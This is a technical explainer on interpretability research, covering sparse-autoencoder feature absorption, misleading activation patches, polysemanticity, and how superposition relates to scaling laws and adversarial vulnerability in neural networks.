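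Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on this word it is about five times as active as latent 6510 typically is, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the layer.

The researchers tested whether the model uses this contribution by prompting it for the first letter of "short" and ablating the active latents one at a time. Ablating latent 1085, the "short" latent, reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect largely disappeared, so most of it had come from the "starts with S" part of the latent.

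Both labels are misleading here. Someone who monitored latent 6510 would conclude that the model had not detected the first letter of "short". Ablating that latent would seem to confirm this, since ablation has no effect on a latent that is already inactive. Someone who ablated latent 1085 might conclude that the model uses the word's meaning to spell it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and wider and sparser autoencoders had more of it. Their measure counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent clearly dominates, so the true rate is probably higher. The worry for safety work is that a latent labelled "deception" could fail to activate on a particular kind of deception because a more specific latent has absorbed it.

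### Too few latents or the wrong sparsity

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites a related problem called hedging, in which an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features. Suppose it has only one latent for features a and b, and b is present in half of the inputs that contain a and in no others. If the latent has the value 1 whenever a is present, a decoder direction of W_a leaves an average squared error of 0.5, while W_a + 0.5W_b leaves only 0.25, so training will produce the mixture. A researcher who labelled this latent "a" would add some b every time they steered with it.

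The number of active latents also matters. In Bal's toy network, an average of only 1.6 features were active per input. Allowing more latents to be active made the reconstruction better and the features worse:

| Latents allowed per input | Reconstruction error | Represented features with a matching latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

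These figures are averages over three runs. With 13 latents available for one or two features, the autoencoder can reconstruct each input accurately from many directions, none of which has to match a feature's direction. Someone who chose the setting by reconstruction error would pick the worst of the four.

We usually don't know how many features are active in a language model, so we can't look up the right sparsity for an autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B tended to miss tokens that start with their letter when the autoencoder was very sparse, and to fire on tokens that don't when it was less sparse.

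### Labels that would fit almost anything

The labels so far had at least some connection to the right feature, but a direction that the network doesn't use at all can also get a convincing label. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent-looking patterns for random directions in the language model BERT. They also found that the top examples for a single neuron could suggest different meanings in different datasets, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). A researcher who used only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the label.

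Researchers now often automate labelling. One language model reads the text that activates a latent most strongly and writes a description, and a second is scored on how well it uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied this method to autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. The scores were surprisingly close to those for fully trained transformers.

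One explanation is that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. If a few words mark a text as legal, a random network's activations will differ between legal and other texts, and an autoencoder can learn a latent that detects the difference. The label "legal text" would then correctly describe when the latent is active, but not anything the network had learned.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary autoencoders with three controls. The first had fixed random decoder directions, and the second had fixed random encoder directions. In the third, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third control scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders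 and 0.50 for guessing.

That result is less damaging than it sounds, because the third control isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in this layer. The encoder was also free to learn. It determines when a latent is active, and the interpretability score measures only that. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

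Other tests separated the controls from ordinary autoencoders to different degrees. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on the model's twelfth layer.

| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random | Decoder fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
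| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the R² of the autoencoder's reconstruction. Causal editing tests whether changing one property of a subject leaves the others unchanged. For example, if an edit makes the model place Paris in Japan, the model should still complete a sentence about the language spoken in Paris with "French".

In 30 comparisons across two models, three layers and several controls, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better on explained variance every time, on concept detection 21 times and on causal editing 20 times. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in some of them may partly reflect too little data. The editing score averages success at making the intended change with success at leaving other properties alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Outside the layer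 in the table, every autoencoder scored between 0.48 and 0.54, which suggests that the edits had little measurable effect there.

Explained variance, the measure that always separated the controls, doesn't test whether an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three types explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3. The fourth type, which used TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

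This test was hard because the layer was at the limit set by compressed sensing, whose formula says that 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 100 dimensions multiplied by a constant. But TopK succeeded, so the activations contained enough information to find the directions. When the researchers made some features much rarer than others, as we would expect in real data, TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. All four found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, while still explaining 71% of the variance.

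### An intervention can open its own pathway

Labels and reconstruction are weak evidence of what a feature does, and interventions can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues show that an intervention can have exactly the predicted effect even if the network normally produces the behaviour in another way. They studied activation patching, in which researchers run a network on one input but replace some of its activations with those from a second input. Patching a direction v replaces only the part of the activations that lies along v. If the output changes as if the second input had been given, researchers often conclude that v carries the relevant information.

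Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden activations, (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h_2 + h_3, which equals x. The output depends on x only through h_3. The first activation, h_1, varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second, h_2, would affect the output if it changed, but it is dormant, meaning it is zero on every input.

Now we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of h_1 and h_2, from the input 5 into the input 1. The activations for the two inputs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their components along v differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the second and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h_3. The patch uses the difference in h_1 to switch on h_2, which never happens when the network runs normally.

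Real transformers allow many such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each layer of neurons has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so the activations can vary along at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions without affecting anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for a misleading direction in the Mary-and-John task, which the model solves partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second.

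They searched for a direction carrying this information in a layer of neurons that earlier work had found to play no significant part in the task. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference.

For comparison, they found another direction in the residual stream, where attention heads are known to write the same information. Patching this direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now usually preferred the wrong name. After a similar removal, patching still reduced the preference by 127.5%.

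The most persuasive result is a control in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of the neuron layer with random numbers and still found a direction in it with an even stronger effect on the model's behaviour. A layer of random weights can't have learned to represent the order of names, so finding such a direction doesn't show that a layer has learned anything.

### Is it really an illusion?

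Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, disagree with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the ineffective part of a direction is a bad test, because in the toy network it also rejects h_3, the direction that carries the information. The removal changes h_3 from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

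The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so on this test the correct direction looks worse than the wrong one. However, Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remaining vector to length 1. If we do this in the toy network, both directions give an output of exactly 5. The network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden layer can affect it, and removing everything else leaves that direction in both cases. The test therefore can't distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one in the toy network, with or without rescaling. In GPT-2, where far more directions can affect the output, the test did give different results for the two directions.

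Wu and colleagues also point out that the misleading direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they see as a failure to find anything. The effect is still large for one direction in one layer. The odds in favour of the right name are normally about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the underlying score lowers them to roughly 6 to 1.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed which facts a model gave. One direction, for example, made a larger version of GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may just produce the answer it was trained to produce, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the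 researchers tested the direction on new names and sentences.

The deeper disagreement is over whether to call these directions illusions. Wu and colleagues consider them real facts about how a network distributes information. That view has some merit in the toy network, where, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, we could rotate the hidden layer so that v takes over the role of h_3. In a transformer, the equivalent rotation would have to mix the neurons of one layer with the residual stream that bypasses them, and it is hard to see why we should treat that mixture as a unit. On either interpretation, a successful patch shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but we need further evidence to find out whether the network itself controls the behaviour in this way.

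### What a test of a feature claim must include

A label such as "Arabic" combines several claims, and one can be false while others are true, as the latent for features 1 and 8 shows. It helps to list the claims and test each one.

| Claim about a latent labelled "Arabic" | Test | Error that the test can catch |
|---|---|---|
| It is active whenever the text is Arabic | Measure its activity on many kinds of Arabic text, including text that didn't suggest the label | Absorption, or a match with the wrong sign |
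| It is inactive otherwise | Measure its activity on other text, including similar scripts and weak activations | A polysemantic latent |
| The model uses it to process Arabic | Ablate it on ordinary Arabic text and compare the effect on Arabic with the effect on everything else | A latent that only correlates with Arabic |
| Turning it on makes the model treat text as Arabic | Steer with the correct sign, at values that the latent takes on real text | An effect that appears only at extreme values |
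| It reflects something the model has learned | Repeat the procedure with random directions and with a network that has random weights | A label that describes only the data |

The first test takes little effort and would have detected all five silent latents in Bal's audit. It requires examples chosen independently of the latent, because if we collect only text on which the latent is active, we will never see the cases where it should be active but isn't.

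Researchers should check the result of an intervention against how the network normally operates. For a patch, they should check whether the part of the direction that affects later layers already varies between the two inputs, and whether patching the whole component has a similar effect. For an ablation, they should record whether the latent was active beforehand, because zero effect suggests that the model doesn't need what the latent represents only if the latent was active.

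The results apply only to the autoencoder tested. Bal's counts changed after retraining with the same settings, so anyone who retrains an autoencoder should test its latents again. Bal also advises using latents to flag outputs for closer review and never letting a latent alone trigger an automatic action.

Even a latent that passes every test in the table may behave differently in combination with others. Bal's audit presented one feature at a time, and the pentagon of features also worked almost perfectly under that condition. To support a feature-level explanation, researchers need to change several latents together, on inputs they did not use to choose the labels, and compare the outcome with a prediction made beforehand.

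## How much of this holds in trained networks?

We can count the features in a toy model and measure the angles between them, but we usually can't do this in a trained network. Researchers instead look for signs that superposition would produce, though all of these could have other causes. The signs include neurons with several meanings, a particular relationship between a model's width and its loss, and mistakes on slightly altered inputs.

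Overlap between directions is easiest to confirm in the output layer, because we can read its directions straight from the weights. A language model has one output direction for every token in its vocabulary. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so these directions can't all be at right angles to one another. It is harder to tell how much the features inside the network overlap, and whether that overlap affects what the network does.

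### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Rotating the feature directions also produces them, as the example with two features and two neurons showed. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) describes another cause, which operates even when the layer has enough neurons to give every feature its own. The paper calls the result incidental polysemanticity because it depends on the random weights a network starts with.

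*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, explains the mechanism using a variant of the basic toy network. This variant has no biases, at least as many neurons as features, and an L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations. Each input contains only one active feature. If we ignore a constant factor, two forces act on the weight W_ik between feature i and neuron k:

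- training increases its size at a rate of (1 − ‖W_i‖²)|W_ik|
- the penalty reduces its size at a constant rate of λ

The weight therefore grows only if its size is above λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²). With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.02 when ‖W_i‖² is 0.5, and 0.2 when ‖W_i‖² is 0.95. As the direction approaches full length, the threshold rises and eliminates more of the smaller weights, until the feature has only one neuron left, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

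In a layer of m neurons trained on n features, two features start with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output prevents this interference, so both features can keep the neuron. The signs are opposite in about half of the cases, which gives roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, that means 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, and still four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths matched the formula fairly well.

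Each of these neurons stores an antipodal pair even though the layer has at least as many dimensions as features. This isn't superposition, but someone who found such a neuron might conclude that the layer had too few dimensions. Widening the layer is also an inefficient way to remove these neurons, since they only disappear when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

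The result may depend on the choice of inputs. No two features occur together in these inputs, so sharing a neuron causes no errors. If two features sometimes did occur together, sharing would cause errors and training might separate them. Lecomte and colleagues think their assumption is fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. They also note that L1 penalties on activations aren't common in modern networks. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause.

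### Counting effective features

Dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, can also make neurons polysemantic. It encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons, so that losing one does little damage. However, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that dropout reduced its measure of superposition. The authors suggest that the redundant copies take up space, which forces the network to leave out features that matter less.

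Their measure starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer. If p_i is latent i's share of the total activity over many inputs, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Four equally active latents count as four effective features (F = 4). If one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Bereska and colleagues count a layer as having superposition if F is greater than the layer's number of dimensions. With dropout, F fell by up to 50% in small networks trained on a logic task.

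In 100 toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights. In trained networks it remains a proxy, because it depends on which latents the autoencoder learns, and failures in those latents affect the count. The exact count can also be unclear. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues give 5,600 effective features in one place and a peak of about 10,000 in another. Both are far above the layer's roughly 500 dimensions.

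The same measure gave a different result for transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. As the researchers reduced the number of dimensions in these networks, the number of effective features never exceeded the number of dimensions, and performance eventually collapsed. Bereska and colleagues think the likely reason is a lack of sparsity. The toy models predict the same result for features that are active on most inputs, since only sparse features can share dimensions without much interference.

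### Words with several senses

Some apparent superposition in language models comes from words with several senses. A neuron that responds to several senses of a word may just detect the word, as in the ablation test with "match". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measures this effect by comparing neuron activity on pairs of sentences, using texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word.

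| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Shares word and meaning | Shares only the word |
| Different word | Shares only the meaning | Shares neither |

The test covered 407 words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, one word used in two senses produced more similar neuron activity than two words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word in two senses and 0.076 for the two words with the same meaning.

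The paper divides this difference by the full range, from pairs that share both word and meaning to pairs that share neither. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. For word embeddings, before any layer has processed them, it is between 0.71 and 0.88. The effect of the shared word therefore seems to enter with the input and fade as later layers disambiguate the word.

Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words responded about equally to both senses, and an autoencoder with four times as many latents did no better. One of these latents was active for 232 different words that each have several senses. It responds to "foot", "church" and "dance", so it can't be detecting any one word, although the paper interprets it as encoding the form of words instead of a concept. It may have no specific meaning, since it was active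 on 47.5% of inputs.

In GPT-2, the paper's correction for this problem reclassifies only about 10% of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, averaged across layers. This is a low estimate because it considers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word, but most of the flagged neurons still need another explanation. The word senses are known from human labels, but the paper measures overlap between patterns of neuron activity as a proxy for overlap between feature directions. The result mainly means that some neurons need one label where researchers had given them two, and it does not support any of the three views over the others.

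### Superposition and the benefit of larger models

A language model's loss falls predictably as the model gets larger, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition is an important reason. They trained the basic toy network on features with different frequencies, often with the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/i^α. They also adjusted the training rule to either shrink the feature vectors or push their lengths towards 1, which let them vary the amount of superposition without changing the data.

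With little superposition, the network stores the most common features and drops the rest. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, so the benefit of extra width depends on the data. If α is greater than 1, the loss is ideally proportional to 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only about 13%.

With strong superposition, the network stores every feature and most of the loss comes from interference. We can estimate how this changes with width by using the lower limit of n(n − m)/m for the sum of squared dot products between n unit directions. Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives

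average squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) ≈ 1/m, when n is much larger than m

A false reading is proportional to the overlap that causes it, and the loss squares the error. If the directions come close to this limit, the loss is proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the loss. In the simulations, this held for many frequency distributions. When α was greater than about 1.5, the loss fell faster, roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues support this account with geometry and simulations, but they haven't solved the model exactly.

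They then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted the equation

L = C/m^a + L_0

where L_0 is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the model's size. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. At 0.91, doubling the width leaves 53% of the size-dependent loss instead of 50%. Published results for another family of models, Chinchilla, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

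This is a good match for such a simple model, but it doesn't show that interference inside language models causes the loss. Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature and measure overlap only in the output layer. This is at best a proxy for the overlap between features that the network represents in earlier layers, such as Arabic script or bugs in code. The average squared overlap in the output layers did fall roughly as 1/m, but it would also do so if the directions were random, so we can't infer that training arranged them to limit interference.

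Wider models also tend to be deeper, which makes the effect of width hard to isolate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers must contribute to the loss, and suggest this contribution falls at a similar rate. They also cite a theory in which the loss falls as 1/m because many parts of a network do the same job and their errors average out. That theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need, but it means an exponent near 1 isn't unique to superposition. A better test would change the amount of overlap in a language model while keeping its width and depth fixed, then check whether the loss changed as predicted.

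If the explanation is right, it favours the view that interference is noise, because the interference only adds to the loss.

### Interference on unusual inputs

Interference is usually small on ordinary inputs because few features are active and their effects partly cancel. An adversarial example can make many small effects add up. If 100 features share 20 dimensions with the least possible overlap, the squared overlaps of each feature with the other 99 add up to 4. Changing the input by a vector of length δ can then change a feature's raw readout by up to δ√(1 + 4), or about 2.2δ, compared with at most δ if the feature had no overlap.

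Elhage and colleagues measured their toy model's vulnerability to adversarial examples, limiting each change to a tenth of the average input's length. The network became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. This was a direct measurement because the features were known. But they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing explanations that don't involve it.

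Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability to adversarial examples. When they generated the examples in a more standard way, vulnerability still rose overall, but it dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs. A network's vulnerability therefore depends on how its feature directions are arranged as well as on the number of features per dimension.

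Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea in a network that adds up the evidence for each class and picks the class with the most. They counted an altered input as a success only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, the successful changes closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any of the sizes they tried.

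That comparison changes the width of the layer as well as the overlap. In another experiment, the width stayed fixed and the network became steadily less robust as it had to fit in more classes. Overlap also helped to explain why altered inputs that fool one network often fool another. Only 5% of the altered inputs transferred between separately trained networks whose arrangements of class directions were unrelated, compared with 98% when correlations in the data led the networks to similar arrangements.

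The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output and read the class directions from the output weights. For each successful change, they compared its effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. With ten classes, the average correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

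The setup itself produces some of this correlation. The network calculates every class score from the same few numbers, so with two dimensions, changing one score almost always changes the others in a way that the geometry determines. The correlation is therefore better evidence that overlap shapes the side effects of an altered input than that overlap makes the alteration work. Shi and colleagues also note that these classifiers had similarly low adversarial robustness at all widths, even with a dimension for each class. This could be due to superposition in earlier layers or to something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

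In all these experiments, interference does no useful work, as the first two views expect, but it does affect behaviour on unusual inputs.

### Does training for robustness reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training them on altered inputs should reduce it. The results depend partly on how researchers measure superposition.

| Study | Network | Measure | Effect of training on altered inputs |
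|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Toy model | Known features | Less superposition, but eliminating it took changes 80% as large as the input |
| Gorton and Lewis | Toy model | Known features | Fewer features per dimension |
| Gorton and Lewis | ResNet18, an image classifier | Reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder | Lower error with the same number of active latents |
| Bereska and colleagues | Image classifiers of several sizes | Effective features | Up to twice as many on simple tasks, up to 60% fewer on harder ones |

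*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that networks trained on altered inputs drop features that small changes easily disrupt, and need less superposition because they have fewer features to store. The paper tests this in a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Thirty of the features have large values, and the other 70 have values 30 times smaller. The 70 weak features stand for patterns that are useful on ordinary inputs but easily disrupted. Training on altered inputs made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest levels, a network trained normally kept all 100.

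The match is striking, but the weak features were also the least important. The loss squares each error, so dropping a weak feature adds about 900 times less to the loss than dropping an equally common strong one. By a rough calculation, the allowed changes were also several times larger than the value of any weak feature, so the network had little chance of preserving them. The experiment supports the idea that robustness training removes features, but it can't show whether networks drop features because those features are fragile or because they matter little.

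The ResNet18 result uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the error should be larger when there is more superposition, and they couldn't think of another reason why the activations of more robust networks would be easier to reconstruct. But the error could be smaller because the activations are simpler, for example if they vary along fewer dimensions. Altered inputs also activated more latents than ordinary ones. Under the stronger of two attacks, they activated an average of 351 latents in the last stage, compared with 126 for ordinary inputs. We would expect this if the attacks work through interference, but it would also happen if they simply produced unusual activations that the autoencoder needed more latents to describe.

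Bereska and colleagues found that robustness training tended to increase the number of effective features in wide networks and on tasks with two classes, and to decrease it in narrow networks and on tasks with ten. They suggest that a network with spare capacity learns extra features as a defence, while one without it loses some. ResNet18 had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a decrease in its number of effective features would fit this account.

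A network can gain effective features without more overlap, since a wide layer may have had room for them. The count also measures how evenly activity is spread over latents, which can change even if the feature directions stay the same. The result is good evidence that more robust networks don't always have fewer features, but it doesn't overturn the direct measurements in toy models.

### When unrelated features affect each other in language models

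In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for interference between individual features in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They used the latents of published sparse autoencoders and measured overlap as the cosine similarity between the latents' directions. To judge whether two latents had related meanings, they compared descriptions of them written by another language model.

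The researchers then chose a target latent, steered the model with another latent whose description was unrelated, and measured whether the predicted next tokens moved towards those associated with the target. The predictions did move towards those tokens, and they moved further when the two latents' directions overlapped more. This pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how similar the descriptions were. The effects were much weaker in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-70M.

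This is evidence against treating features as geometrically independent, and it resembles the spillover in the pentagon. A researcher who steered with the first latent and got output about the second latent's concept could wrongly conclude that the model connects the two concepts.

The study doesn't establish that the features interfere in normal use, because steering can cause a collision that ordinary text would not. Latents are also only estimates of features, and some of the overlap may come from the autoencoder. For instance, absorption gave the latent for "short" part of the direction for words starting with S. Those two latents would have different descriptions, yet steering with one should affect the other because "short" does start with S.

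A second steering method, which didn't use the latents' directions, had about ten times the effect. But this effect no longer depended much on overlap, and steering with the target itself worked less well than steering with unrelated latents, so overlap between the recovered directions doesn't seem to explain the larger shifts. Interventions based on patterns shared by the two small models also shifted the outputs of larger models from other families. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that interference has a common structure across models. In the toy model of Olah and colleagues, by contrast, interference weights differed between training runs.

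A common structure would fit the third view, because it would suggest that overlap reflects something about the data. But it wouldn't show that networks compute with the overlap. The main result is that steering has larger side effects when directions overlap more, which we would expect on any of the three views. To distinguish the views, researchers would need to remove the interference between two features on ordinary text and see whether the model's predictions got better or worse.
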